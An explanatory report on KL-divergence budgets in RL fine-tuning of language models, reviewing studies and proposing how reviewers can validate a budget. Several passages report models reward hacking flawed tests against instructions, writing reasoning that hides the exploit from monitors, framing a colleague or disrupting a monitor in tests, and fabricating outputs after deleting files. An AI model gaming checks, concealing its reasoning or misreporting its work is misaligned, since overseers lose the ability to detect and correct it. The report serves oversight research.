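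With a KL budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counts as neutral and earns 0.5, and empty lines are so short that many more replies fit into a conversation. The teacher used much of its budget on the first few silences. After that, more silence was likely under Mixtral too, so continuing used very little of the budget. The teacher also switched from double to single spacing, which made room for still more replies. With 10 nats, it used almost its whole budget on silence but could not produce it every time.

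GPT-3.5 Turbo then compared pairs of conversations. The table shows how often it preferred the policy with the smaller budget. Mixtral without any training counts as a budget of zero.

| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| 0 against 10 nats | 84.7% | 71.0% |
| 0 against 20 nats | 88.7% | 96.0% |
| 10 against 20 nats | 82.3% | 85.7% |

Doubling a conversation's length while keeping the total budget fixed halves the average divergence per token. But the share of silent replies stayed about the same with a budget of 10 nats and rose with 20. A reviewer who saw only the per-token figure would have thought the longer conversations were safer.

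Cohen and colleagues think the silent teacher is further from real people than from Mixtral. If a reference model does something one time in 22,000, a policy can do it every time with a KL divergence of 10 nats. They find it implausible that teachers stay silent through even that share of recorded conversations, though nobody counted how often this happens. Mixtral learned from web text, which includes blank worksheets and dialogue templates, so it may have predicted its data correctly. If so, the mistake would be treating web text as a record of a trusted teacher. Premise 3 fails under either explanation, but the repair is better imitation if Mixtral predicted its data poorly and better examples if it predicted the data correctly.

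### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose a different reference model, taken from Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*. It keeps a set of plausible candidates for how people behave and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them gives it. These minimums usually add up to less than 1, and the imitator uses the remaining probability to ask a person what to do. Here is an invented example with three equally plausible candidates:

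| | Reply | Decline | Delete the files | Ask for help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate 1 | 60% | 40% | 0% | |
| Candidate 2 | 70% | 30% | 0% | |
| Candidate 3 | 50% | 30% | 20% | |
| Average (ordinary imitator) | 60% | 33% | 7% | |
| Lowest (cautious imitator) | 50% | 30% | 0% | 20% |

If one of the candidates describes people correctly, the lowest probability that any candidate gives an action can't be higher than the true one. The policy's log ratio to the cautious imitator is then always at least as large as its log ratio to the people, so a policy within K nats of the imitator is also within K nats of the people. That restores the inference that failed in the coin example. The guarantee holds with high probability if the original collection included the correct candidate and the imitator discards candidates slowly enough.

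Cohen, Hutter and Nanda also prove that the chance that the imitator asks for help falls to zero over time. In their toy example, an imitator learned to choose restaurant features for a travel agency's clients from about half a million candidates. It asked for help about 487 times in 32,768 steps. Only about 12,300 of those steps involved a client's request, so it asked for help on about 4% of the steps that required a decision.

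Nobody knows how to build this for a language model. It would have to track every plausible account of how people write, and a trained network provides only one. A developer could train several networks and take the minimum of their probabilities for each token, but Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to endorse this where catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the networks cover all the relevant possibilities. Networks trained on the same text might well share the same blind spots. Disagreement over wording is another obstacle. If it left a 1% chance of asking at each token, the imitator would finish a 1,000-token answer without asking only about once in 23,000 attempts.

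The remedy also restricts the agent to things that people might do. LessWrong commenters on *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* objected that this stops being useful when we want an AI to do what people can't. One argued that rewards cover more than examples of behavior do, since we can recognize a won chess game or a cure for malaria even if we would never have thought of the steps. Cohen and colleagues concede part of this, and aim for performance that is somewhat superhuman and not catastrophic. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) studies another theoretical design, which acts on the agent's beliefs about reward. The agent believes that rewards could be hugely negative, although the real ones lie between 0 and 1, so after a long run of high rewards it becomes risk-averse about novel schemes.

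### How far the theory reaches

Solomonoff induction requires unlimited computation, and no language model performs it. Cohen and colleagues reply that it represents extremely careful, open-minded prediction, so its failure should worry us as real systems become more careful. This is a reasonable ground for suspicion, but nobody has calculated Δ for a real network, and no theorem ensures that a network gives simple strange behavior as much probability as the ideal imitator does. The network might give it less probability or much more.

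As with heavy-tailed errors, training would still have to find the bad policy, and Cohen and colleagues say that the reference models and training methods of their time were too weak to show the full failure. Their experiment supports the claim that training can redirect an imitator toward simple behavior with only a small KL penalty. But the behavior in the experiment was silence, which is simple for reasons unrelated to reward, so the result doesn't support the claim that reward-seeking policies are simple because they seek reward.

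Developers often use a reference model that they have already fine-tuned on chosen demonstrations, according to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Such a model is still an imitator, but it imitates people whom the developer selected, and it would probably take many more nats to make it stop replying than it took with Mixtral. Chatbots also start afresh with each conversation, which leaves less time for the reward from switching behavior to outweigh the one-time KL penalty for the switch. The theory is most relevant to agents that run for a long time in changing conditions.

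### When the reasoning stays behind

A KL penalty can also make bad behavior harder to see. Many recent models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and developers read it for signs of trouble. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, noticed a problem with relying on this reasoning while reproducing an Anthropic experiment. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) trained open models on programming problems that were usually too hard for them. The test environment had three known flaws that let a program pass without solving the problem. In one version, the prompt described the flaws and told the model not to exploit them.

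The models still learned to exploit flaws at most of the KL penalty strengths tried. With a penalty, their written reasoning often described an honest attempt at the problem even though the program that followed exploited a flaw.

In June 2026 the same researchers published a follow-up, *Preliminary investigation: KL penalties in RL can increase CoT unfaithfulness*. They call reasoning unfaithful if it doesn't match what the model then does, and they used a language model to judge this. They trained Olmo, a 32-billion-parameter model, with and without the penalty, using three random seeds. The penalized runs were consistently less faithful. For Qwen 2.5, a model of the same size, they used one seed. About 70% of its reasoning was unfaithful without the penalty and nearly 100% with it.

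Their preferred explanation is that the penalty suppresses any mention of the exploit. If a model can exploit a flaw without reasoning about it first, describing the exploit earns no extra reward. The penalty still pulls the reasoning toward the reference model's, which describes honest attempts. The penalty applies to the program too, but the reward for the exploit outweighs it. In line with this, divergence from the reference model on reasoning tokens was much lower in runs with unfaithful reasoning.

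*Predicting When RL Training Breaks Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Kaufmann, Lindner and colleagues, 2026) gives a general account of such cases by distinguishing rewards for the final output from rewards for the text of the reasoning. A reward for reasoning in capital letters is harmless because the model can still describe an exploit in capitals, but a reward for never mentioning exploits conflicts with an output reward that the model can earn by using them. In the paper's experiments, oversight through the reasoning broke down when the two rewards conflicted and survived otherwise. AISI's researchers argue that a KL penalty acts as an unstated reward on the reasoning and can create the same conflict without anyone intending it.

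Kaufmann and colleagues also found that conflicting rewards had this effect only under strong pressure, whereas AISI's penalty made up only 2–3% of the training loss. The two results may be compatible, because Kaufmann and colleagues mainly studied tasks that a model has to reason through in writing, while the exploits AISI studied needed no such reasoning.

An exact KL penalty should not have this effect. At the optimum, training multiplies the probabilities of all responses with the same reward by the same factor, so the share of exploiting responses that admit the exploit would be the same as in the reference model. Olmo's reasoning was mostly faithful in the unpenalized runs, which suggests that the reasoning in the reference model's rare exploits was too. If so, the penalized runs did not reach the optimum. One possible reason is that GRPO and similar methods penalize each token separately,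 so they don't reward a description of the exploit for making the program that follows more probable under the reference model.

Applying the KL penalty only to the program, and not to the reasoning, roughly halved the rate of unfaithful reasoning. Subtracting 0.5 points for unfaithful reasoning, when passing the tests earned 4 points, made the reasoning almost entirely faithful. The researchers worry about the second remedy because it trains the model against the judge meant to catch unfaithful reasoning, and the judge's verdict is another proxy. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, avoid a judge by rewarding reasoning that carries information about the model's own output. This improved oversight in three models with degraded reasoning, though a KL penalty had not caused the degradation in any of them.

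Models whose reasoning faithfully described their exploits behaved badly in unrelated tests about three times as often as models whose reasoning did not, for instance by framing a colleague or disrupting a monitor. A model that reasons about cheating may learn a broader lesson from it than one that has only memorized a trick. But Golechha and colleagues had warned in their first study that unfaithful reasoning can make misbehavior harder to detect, so the gap may partly reflect misbehavior that the tests missed in the models with unfaithful reasoning.

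The researchers doubt how much this matters for commercial models. Outsiders don't know whether the leading laboratories use KL penalties. The same three easy exploits also worked on every problem, and a developer might have filtered them out. Newer models may also reason more faithfully to begin with.

Other evidence makes the result harder to dismiss. When UK AISI's researchers asked three commercial models to find known exploits without written reasoning, the models almost always succeeded. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that base models which predict text better also reason better without writing it down, so finding exploits this way should become easier as models improve. In separate tests for cheating, AISI found that every model attempted it, often without mentioning it in the written reasoning.

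### Acceptance tests for a reference model

A reviewer has to test the frozen checkpoint from which the developer measured the KL divergence, and can't substitute results for the original base model or the finished product. If the developer reset the reference model during training, the last reference model has itself been optimized against the proxy, so the reviewer also needs to test the first one.

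Suppose a reviewer reads 3,000 of the reference model's responses from ordinary use and finds no harmful ones. The true rate of harmful responses is then below 0.1% with 95% confidence. A KL budget of 0.1 nats lets a rate of 0.1% rise to as much as 3.7%, so the pass mark should apply to the rate the budget permits rather than the rate the reviewer observes.

Prediction accuracy is a poor test for responses that no trusted person would give, as the coin example showed. To find them, the reviewer can sample from the reference model and ask qualified people which responses none of them would have written. Many of the prompts should describe unfamiliar situations, where the theory predicts such responses are most likely.

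The reviewer lists simple bad strategies that the proxy might reward, such as silence, constant agreement or repeating the user's words, and writes out a long conversation that follows each one. The negative log of the reference model's probability for the agent's side of that conversation estimates the KL divergence, in nats, that the strategy requires. If silence requires 15 nats, a budget of 20 does not rule it out. The true requirement may be even lower, because other conversations could follow the same strategy.

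The reviewer directly tests the second half of Premise 3 by training a policy, in a secure setting, to be as harmful as possible within the proposed budget. If this attack succeeds, it refutes the premise at that budget, but if it fails, it shows only that this attempt did not find a harmful policy.

**The reference model also needs enough variety in its outputs.** A developer could pass some of these tests by concentrating nearly all of the model's probability on a few outputs, but that causes a different failure. *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (2022) held a reference policy's average action fixed and reduced the variation around it. The KL term and the gradients exploded, and training became unstable or stopped improving. If two normal distributions have the same variance, cutting that variance tenfold while keeping their means fixed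 multiplies the KL divergence between them by ten, so even a harmless change to the policy soon exhausts the budget.

If the reference model reasons in writing, the reviewer can test whether that reasoning is honest by planting a known flaw in a test environment and reading the model's reasoning in the cases where it exploits the flaw. If the reasoning usually conceals the exploit, even an exact KL penalty would preserve that habit. If the reference model's reasoning discloses the exploit but the trained policy's does not, the reviewer should ask for the KL divergence on reasoning tokens and output tokens separately, and for a comparison run with no penalty on the reasoning tokens.

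## Which developers still use these limits?

A KL penalty toward a fixed reference model was standard in early RLHF. Many recent training recipes use a very weak penalty or none, especially when the reward comes from an automatic check instead of a reward model. Several developers now limit how far the policy moves from the model that generated the latest training samples, which makes training more stable but does not cap how far the policy moves over the whole run.

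### From standard practice to an option

OpenAI's InstructGPT (2022), the forerunner of ChatGPT, used a KL penalty with β = 0.02, and Meta's Llama 2 (2023) used 0.01 or 0.005, depending on the model's size. Even with the penalty, InstructGPT got worse on public language benchmarks, so OpenAI mixed ordinary pretraining text into the reinforcement learning, as Lambert recounts. At Anthropic, Bai and colleagues (2022) set β to 0.001 and suspected that the penalty was unnecessary.

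The case for a KL penalty is weaker still for reasoning models, which learn mostly from problems with checkable answers. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero (2025) with a penalty weight of β = 0.001 and replaced the reference model with the current policy every 400 steps, so the penalty never held the policy near its original starting point. DAPO, an open recipe that ByteDance and Tsinghua University published in March 2025, dropped the penalty. Its developers argued that a model learning to reason at length moves far from its starting point anyway. For V3.2 (December 2025), DeepSeek varied the penalty's strength by subject and found that a weak penalty or none could work better for mathematics.

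Some teams found that they needed a KL penalty. In *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), removing it easily led to training collapse, and a β of 0.0001 was enough to prevent this. The researchers thought the collapse might be specific to their task, spatial reasoning from images.

### What the 2026 reports state

In his 2026 lecture, Lambert says the KL penalty is disappearing from recipes for agents, and names GLM-5, Kimi and TMax as examples. The developers' reports partly support his claim.

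Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University trained **GLM-5**, a 744-billion-parameter model, in three stages of reinforcement learning, for reasoning, agentic tasks and general conversation. In *GLM-5* (2026), the team reports removing the KL term from the reasoning stage "to accelerate RL improvement". Lambert describes this as removing the penalty outright, but the team reports the removal only for that stage and doesn't say whether the general stage used a penalty. A reviewer would most want to know about the general stage, because it uses learned reward models, including a type that the team considers especially easy to exploit.

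A reviewer could also mistake GLM-5's setting "β = 2", a bound on numerical mismatch, for a KL penalty.

GLM-5's training ends with a step that resembles a KL penalty. To recover skills lost during training, the team trains the model toward checkpoints from earlier stages, rewarding each token by the log ratio of the checkpoint's probability to the model's. The average of this reward over tokens the model generates is the negative KL divergence from the checkpoint. But some of these checkpoints had already gone through reinforcement learning, so staying close to them does not keep the model close to its original starting point.

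**Kimi.** According to Lambert, Moonshot AI's recipes from Kimi K2 (July 2025) to K3 (July 2026) have no KL penalty and no reference policy. The *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026) confirms that there is no fixed reference model, but the recipe does include a penalty equal to a coefficient τ times the squared log ratio between the current policy and the previous one, which generated the samples. Apart from a factor of two, the squared log ratio is the k2 estimator of KL divergence, measured from a reference model that changes during training.

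**TMax** is a recipe from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) and its collaborators for training small models to work in a computer terminal. Lambert is one of its developers. *Tmax* (Ivison, Yin and colleagues, 2026) reports that runs often collapsed after 300 steps. A small KL penalty made the collapse less severe but lowered the overall reward, so the developers set β to zero. The paper gives no figures for this trade-off, so a reviewer can't judge how much reward they would have given up for the extra stability. They dealt with the instability in other ways, such as computing the model's final layer at higher precision and drawing 32 responses per task instead of 8.

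Much less is publicly known about closed models. As the UK AISI researchers noted, outsiders don't know whether the leading laboratories use KL penalties, and OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update included neither a β nor a KL divergence.

### What a penalty does to a pass/fail reward

GLM-5's short explanation makes sense for rewards of 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. Let $q$ be the reference model's success rate on a problem and $z$ the trained policy's. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) derives the best success rate under a KL penalty:

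$$\frac{z}{1-z} = \frac{q}{1-q}\,e^{1/\beta}.$$

The penalty multiplies the odds of success by a fixed factor, so the success rate $z$ never reaches 100%. With β = 0.1, the best attainable rate is 99.98% on a problem that the reference model solves one time in five, 96% if it solves it one time in a thousand, and 2% if it solves it one time in a million. The reduction in the attainable rate therefore falls almost entirely on the hardest problems, which are the ones developers most want the model to learn.

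At β = 0.001 the factor is $e^{1000}$, and the penalty has practically no effect on the optimum. If the reference model passes a problem one time in a million, a policy that always passes it is 13.8 nats away. The penalty for that distance is 0.014 points, while the reward for passing is a full point. These figures don't apply exactly to GRPO, which rescales rewards and applies the penalty token by token. A coefficient this small may still steady the training, as it did for the visual reasoning model, but it does not limit how far the policy eventually moves from the reference model. A developer can therefore truthfully report using a KL penalty that barely changes the optimum.

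### Limits on drift from the sampling model

Training agents created a different problem. A terminal task can take more than 20 turns, so the policy may have changed by the time it learns from a finished attempt. The software that generates text also computes slightly different probabilities from the software that trains the model. Both discrepancies make the updates unreliable. In the TMax runs, instability grew after 10 turns and did not appear in pilot experiments with fewer than 5. Lambert concludes that developers now have to prevent drift from the model that produced the samples, rather than drift from the initial model.

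The new methods discard the training signal from any token for which the discrepancy is too large, but they measure it differently:

| Recipe | What it compares | When it ignores a token |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5, reasoning stage | The same model's probabilities in the training and generating software | One is more than twice the other |
| Kimi K2.5 | The current policy and the one that generated the sample | The log ratio falls outside a set interval |
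| TMax | The current policy and the one that generated the sample | The probabilities differ by more than 0.1 |

GLM-5's rule compares the probabilities that two programs compute for the same version of the model, so it does not measure learning and would permit any amount of movement if the programs agreed. The team also clips the ratio between the new and old policies, as in PPO, but describes its training as entirely on-policy. If that means one update per batch of samples, the clipping never takes effect.

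The other two rules do restrict movement, but only until the policy generates new samples. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) analyzes a Kimi-style method that makes the total easy to calculate. With $\pi_t$ the current policy, $b$ a baseline and $\eta$ a step size, each update minimizes the average of

$$\left(\frac{1}{\eta}\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_t(y)} - r(y) + b\right)^2.$$

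If the baseline makes the new probabilities sum to 1, the minimum is zero, at $\pi(y) = \pi_t(y)\,e^{\eta(r(y)-b)}$. This is the solution for a KL penalty with β = 1/η, measured from the current policy. Training this way therefore amounts to resetting the reference model after every update, and k updates move the policy as far as a single penalty with β = 1/(kη) would. In the answer-length example with η = 0.1, each update moves the policy by at most about 0.0003 nats, but after 100 updates it pads 97% of its answers and is 1.45 nats from where it started.

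Gao and colleagues note that PPO's limit on each update makes the distance from the initial policy grow much more slowly if the implementation is well tuned. A long run will still cross a given budget, though it takes longer to do so.

TMax's rule also restrains rare behavior only weakly. Its developers use a method called DPPO, which measures the difference between two probabilities because their ratio is erratic when both are tiny. If a token's probability rises from one in a million to one in a hundred, the difference is less than 0.01, far below the threshold of 0.1. The rule would allow this ten-thousandfold increase even between one set of samples and the next, while PPO's ratio limit would take effect much earlier.

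### Does reinforcement learning stay close by itself?

Even without a KL penalty, reinforcement learning tends to change a model less than one might expect. Shenfeld and colleagues found that, among the many policies that do well on a new task, reinforcement learning favors those with a low KL divergence from the original policy, a tendency they call "RL's Razor". According to Lambert, they attribute this to the model learning from its own responses. Whether training also lowered the probability of bad responses made no discernible difference.

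We can see why for a pass/fail reward. Suppose a policy always passes, and the reference model passes with probability $q$. The policy's KL divergence from the reference model is then

$$\ln\frac{1}{q} + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\text{the policy's passing responses}\,\|\,\text{the reference model's passing responses}).$$

The first term is unavoidable, but the second is zero if the policy keeps the reference model's passing responses in their original proportions. Sampling a model's own responses and reinforcing those that pass tends to roughly preserve these proportions. Fine-tuning on someone else's solutions replaces the model's passing responses with different ones, which makes the second term large.

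The effect on other abilities can be large. Lambert cites an experiment by Chu and colleagues (2025) in which models learned to navigate using absolute directions, such as north and east, and then took a test with relative ones, such as left and right. Reinforcement learning raised accuracy from 80.8% to 91.8%, while supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates supplied examples, reduced it to 1.3%.

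However, a tendency to stay close is not a budget, because nobody fixes the distance in advance. The distance depends on how unlikely success was to begin with. Lambert shows a run of about a million episodes without a KL penalty in which the divergence rose and then fluctuated while the reward kept climbing. He considers this healthy, but nothing in the training would have stopped the divergence from rising further. In Ackermann and colleagues' experiments, the mathematics policy that learned to fool its judge also had no penalty.

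The razor can favor the wrong solution. Suppose the reference model solves a programming problem honestly one time in a million, and one time in a hundred writes code that just recognizes the tests. The KL divergence from the reference model is then 13.8 nats for a policy that always solves the problem honestly and 4.6 nats for one that always cheats. The closest policy that always passes cheats 9,999 times in 10,000. A validator can use the razor as a reason to expect a lower KL divergence than supervised fine-tuning would produce, but not to support Premise 3, because policies near the reference model may be the ones that cheat.

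### Are verifiable rewards safer?

Lambert attributes the declining role of the penalty to verifiable rewards, which he says are much less prone to overoptimization than reward models. If he is right, dropping the penalty gives up little protection. In the experiments already described, an exact answer check gave better results without a penalty than with one, which is evidence for his view. A pass/fail reward also has a fixed range, so its errors can't be larger than one point and the heavy-tail problem doesn't arise.

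*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), argues that verifiable rewards cover too little of what people want, although people often assume they are robust because a program computes them. A check on the final answer gives the same reward whether the answer came from sound reasoning, a lucky guess or a fabricated argument. An agent with access to files and tools can also rewrite the tests.

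The visual reasoning team saw a simple version of this in 2025. Their check required the model to put its thinking between two markers, but the model sometimes left the space empty. When the team added a reward for length, the model produced extra empty pairs of markers, which earned more reward. A KL penalty might not have helped, since the models in the UK AISI study exploited flawed tests even with one.

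TMax offers evidence on both sides. Its developers asked another language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to classify their original 14,601 training tasks by their main fault:

| Classification | Share of tasks |
|---|---|
| The check is too weak to establish that the work was done | 76.4% |
| The answer or the tests are visible to the agent | 10.9% |
| No fault found | 7.7% |
| Other faults | 5.0% |

These judgments come from one model, and a model trained on a task with a weak check may not exploit it. Training on the original tasks still raised the 9-billion-parameter model's score on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a separate set of terminal tasks, from 16.1% to 28.8%. That gain would be hard to explain if the model had mostly learned to cheat.

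But the model had learned to cheat sometimes. In a light review of its behavior on another version of the benchmark, Ivison and colleagues found two clear cases. Asked to break a cipher, the model read the secret key from the program's memory, called this cheating in its reasoning, and submitted the result anyway. In the other, it accidentally deleted the documents it was supposed to process, created placeholders with the same names, and wrote the expected results by hand. Both attempts scored zero, but a training task with weaker checks than the benchmark's might have rewarded them.

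Lambert's comparison may well be true on average. A reward model is slightly wrong about nearly every response, so optimization can find errors to exploit almost anywhere. A check can be right about almost all responses but completely wrong about a few. Whether training goes wrong then depends on whether the policy ever produces one of those few, and this can't be detected from the reward, because a successful exploit scores the same as a legitimate solution. A validator should therefore assess the particular check, and not accept the label "verifiable" as a substitute for a limit.

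### What a reviewer can use instead

If a developer trains a model without a KL penalty but sets the stopping criteria in advance, those criteria can serve as an optimization budget.

**Steps** are the easiest limit to audit. Ivison and colleagues planned 500 steps for most runs. According to Ai2's model card, *tmax 9b* (2026), the released checkpoint comes from step 200, which the developers chose afterward by early stopping because it scored best on the Terminal-Bench Lite benchmark. Because they used that benchmark to select the checkpoint, its score there is probably slightly inflated, and its Terminal-Bench 2.1 result is better evidence.

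The number of responses is more useful than the number of steps for judging which errors could have turned up in training. TMax learns from 256 responses per step, or 51,200 by step 200. A one-in-a-million response would probably not have appeared by then, unless training had first made similar responses more common.

**Passes over the data** matter most for methods such as DPO, which reuse a fixed set of responses and can overoptimize within a single pass. In reinforcement learning, the policy writes new responses each time, so a second pass over the same prompts is less repetitive, but it still gives the policy another chance to learn the quirks of each prompt's check.

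Compute alone is a poor measure of optimization. Generating responses uses a large share of it, and an agent that takes more turns uses more compute without necessarily receiving more updates. A compute cap still limits the run as a whole, and an outsider may be able to verify it from invoices.

**The proxy score** provides a stopping point when the reward is pass or fail. If all 32 responses to a task pass, none is better than the group's average, so the task no longer changes the policy. Ivison and colleagues discard such groups. On an easier set of tasks, they discarded so many that by the end they had to generate seven times the minimum number of responses needed to fill a batch. A developer could agree in advance to stop once a certain share of tasks reaches this point. But a task also stops changing the policy when all 32 responses pass by cheating, so someone has to read a sample of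 them.

None of these figures can be converted into nats without measuring the KL divergence, but a reviewer can still measure it when a developer has dropped the penalty. TMax's 9-billion-parameter model started directly from Qwen 3.5 9B, and both are public, so a reviewer could measure the divergence between them. If a developer releases only the final model, the reviewer would also need the checkpoint from just before reinforcement learning.

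## What budget could a validator justify?

Under Premise 4, the ceiling is where gains in proxy reward still bring gains in true reward. A developer could try to calculate that point from the amount of preference data, predict it from the early part of a measured curve, or train past it and see where quality drops. A validator should accept only a number found by training past the point, and only for the reward model and settings that produced it.

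### A budget from the amount of data

More human comparisons make a reward model more accurate, so they should support a larger budget. Aouad and colleagues worked out how much larger in a simplified model. True rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, and only a fraction p of all possible responses can serve as answers to a given prompt. The developer has M comparisons. These involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM are usable for any one prompt, and they carry no information about other responses. At best, a policy can pick the best of those 2pM. The KL bound from earlier applies too, so

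$$\text{gain in true reward} \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}.$$

Once K reaches ln(1 + 2pM), a larger budget can't raise this limit. The paper shows how much gain is achievable by using the comparisons on every pair from a smaller set of √(2M) responses. With 300,000 comparisons, this fully ranks 774 responses. About p√(2M) of the ranked responses are usable for a given prompt, and always choosing the best of them takes about ln(p√(2M)) nats. Up to that budget, extra nats can still bring real gains.

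For M = 300,000 the two bounds are:

| p | Gains still achievable up to (nats) | No further gain possible beyond (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.7 | 13.3 |
| 0.1 | 4.3 | 11.0 |
| 0.01 | 2.0 | 8.7 |

Both bounds grow with the logarithm of M, so the budget should too. Ten times as many comparisons would justify only 1.2 to 2.3 more nats. The harder problem is p, which measures how far comparisons made for one prompt carry over to others. Aouad and colleagues call it a stylized quantity, and their experiments don't estimate it.

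The bounds also don't show where true reward starts to fall. In the proof, the proxy is the best possible estimate of true reward given the comparisons, so true reward levels off and never declines. Going over budget would only waste nats. Declines come from the additional errors that real reward models make.

The experiments support the slow growth. A 70-billion-parameter gold model compared responses from a 4-billion-parameter chatbot, and the researchers trained proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 of the comparisons. They ran best-of-n on 128 new prompts and recorded the highest gold reward each proxy reached at any n. For the smallest proxy, a formula based on √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 99.0% for one based on log M. When simulated noise flipped a third of the labels, log M fitted slightly better. For the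 two larger proxies, √(log M) fitted better when labels were noise-free.

This near-tie affects the budget. Suppose the peak reward grows with the square root of the budget, as in the formula. If the peak reward also grows like √(log M), increasing M from 600 to 300,000 comparisons doubles the budget. If it grows like log M, the same increase quadruples the budget.

The fits describe the peak's height but not its location. The researchers drew 8,192 responses per prompt, so best-of-n ended at about 8 nats, well short of the 13.3-nat bound. They used no human labels and trained no policy. PPO uses far more KL than best-of-n for the same gain, so a trained policy might need a higher ceiling. The law therefore gives only an order of magnitude. With 300,000 comparisons, a proposed budget of 10 nats is unsurprising, but 1,000 nats would need an explanation.

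### Step 1: state the claim

In this example, whose numbers are all invented, a bank's supplier trains an assistant to answer customers' questions. The reference model has learned from answers written by bank staff. The supplier fits a reward model to 40,000 staff comparisons and trains the policy with PPO. It will retrain the assistant every month on new questions, always starting from the same reference model.

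The bank needs a budget because it retrains the model every month. If it planned to release only one version, it could test that version thoroughly and ignore how far training had moved it. But it can't run a full study every month, so it wants a limit that lets it rely partly on the first study.

A vague claim would make the rest of the review pointless. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use in a given setting. In this one, Google DeepMind argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by covertly pursuing its own goals. Six reviewers spent about a day a week on it for three months. They found no definition of "severe harm" and had to supply their own. They also couldn't tell whether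 the case covered the language model alone or its tools as well, who would use the system, or what would make the case invalid.

The bank's validator asks for the same details and gets this claim:

*For the next twelve months, any monthly version trained with the current reward model and settings, and no more than K nats per response from the original reference model, will give answers that bank staff prefer to the reference model's at least half the time in every major topic. Fewer than one answer in 10,000 will cause a customer to lose money or miss a legal deadline. The claim covers single text answers, without access to accounts or tools.*

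### Step 2: question the proposed number

The supplier proposes K = 100. In a pilot, it trained to 10 nats, collected staff ratings along the way and fitted Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning. It got α = 1 and β = 0.3 (the curve's β, not the penalty's). Squaring the formula's peak distance gives the peak in nats:

$$K_{\text{peak}} = e^{2(\alpha/\beta - 1)}.$$

With the supplier's figures this is 106 nats, but small errors in β again move the peak a long way:

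| β | Peak (nats) |
|---|---|
| 0.27 | 223 |
| 0.30 | 106 |
| 0.33 | 58 |
| 0.36 | 35 |

A 10% error in β puts the peak at 58 or 223 nats, depending on the direction of the error. Near β = 0.3, each 1% of error moves the peak by about 7%, because the peak depends exponentially on α/β.

In practice, errors in α and β partly cancel, since the fitted curve must pass close to the measured points. If the ratings determine the reward accurately near 9 nats, a β that is 10% too high comes with an α that is about 3% too high. The range then narrows to 71 to 175 nats, which is still too wide to set a ceiling.

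As the supplier might point out, the curve is flat near the top, so a small error loses little of the possible gain. If β is really 0.3, stopping at 58 nats gives up 4% of that gain, and continuing to 223 nats gives up 9%. But if β is really 0.36, training to 106 nats loses 23%. The formula may also stop fitting somewhere beyond 10 nats, where the pilot has no data.

*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues that nobody can locate in advance the point at which more optimization starts to do damage. Training never fully achieves the objective developers specify, and that objective never fully captures what they want. Without a mathematical description of these gaps, we can't tell harmless ones from those that become disastrous under strong optimization. The paper concludes that general-purpose AI needs a principled limit on optimization.

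The bank's supplier can still find the peak by training past it, because a bad answer in a test environment harms no customers. Maier and colleagues worry mostly about autonomous systems that might resist correction. Training those systems past the peak would not be safe, because doing so could itself cause an accident.

### Step 3: measure the curve and set the ceiling

The supplier trains a policy well past the likely peak and saves checkpoints at 2.5, 5, 10, 20, 40 and 80 nats. For each pair of neighboring checkpoints, staff compare answers to 2,000 new customer questions, once per question, without knowing which checkpoint wrote which answer. These staff did not label data for the reward model, and none of their judgments go into it.

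The test assumes quality has a single peak. If the peak were at or before 10 nats, quality would fall between 10 and 20. So if the 20-nat checkpoint is better than the 10-nat one, the peak must be beyond 10. The validator tests the pairs in order and stops at the first where the later checkpoint fails to win convincingly. Testing in a fixed order keeps the overall chance of setting the limit too high at 5%. With 2,000 comparisons, a convincing win means winning at least 51.8% of them.

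| Pair (nats) | Staff preferred the later checkpoint | Convincing win? |
|---|---|---|
| 5 against 2.5 | 57.2% | yes |
| 10 against 5 | 56.1% | yes |
| 20 against 10 | 54.9% | yes |
| 40 against 20 | 51.2% | no |
| 80 against 40 | 44.3% | no |

The best guess is that the peak lies between 20 and 80 nats, but the lower confidence limit is 10. A second run with a different random seed gives the same limit. If it had given 5, the validator would have used 5. The validator sets the ceiling slightly lower, at 9 nats, to allow for error in measuring the divergence.

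As a rough check, the bounds from Aouad and colleagues are 5.6 and 11.3 nats for 40,000 comparisons and p = 1, so 9 is reasonable and 100 would have been surprising.

This procedure needs no formula for the curve, but its two runs take 20,000 comparisons, or about 670 hours of reading at two minutes each. It is also cautious enough to give up some quality, since staff preferred the 20-nat answers to the 10-nat ones 55% of the time. To defend a limit of 20 nats, the bank would have to show that the 40-nat checkpoint is better than the 20-nat one. If staff truly prefer the 40-nat answers 51.2% of the time, an 80% chance of showing this takes about 11,000 comparisons of that pair alone. A flatter curve would require even more comparisons to show that quality is still rising.

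Staff may also prefer answers that only look right, so the bank asks product specialists to check 500 of the answers against its terms and fees. If later checkpoints made more factual errors, the validator would discard the preference results for checkpoints beyond the point where errors began to rise.

### Step 4: check what the average hides

The first monthly version averages 8.1 nats from the reference model, within the ceiling. Staff compare its answers with the reference model's on 400 new questions from each of four topics.

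| Topic | Share of questions | KL divergence (nats) | Staff preferred the new version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards and payments | 60% | 6 | 88% |
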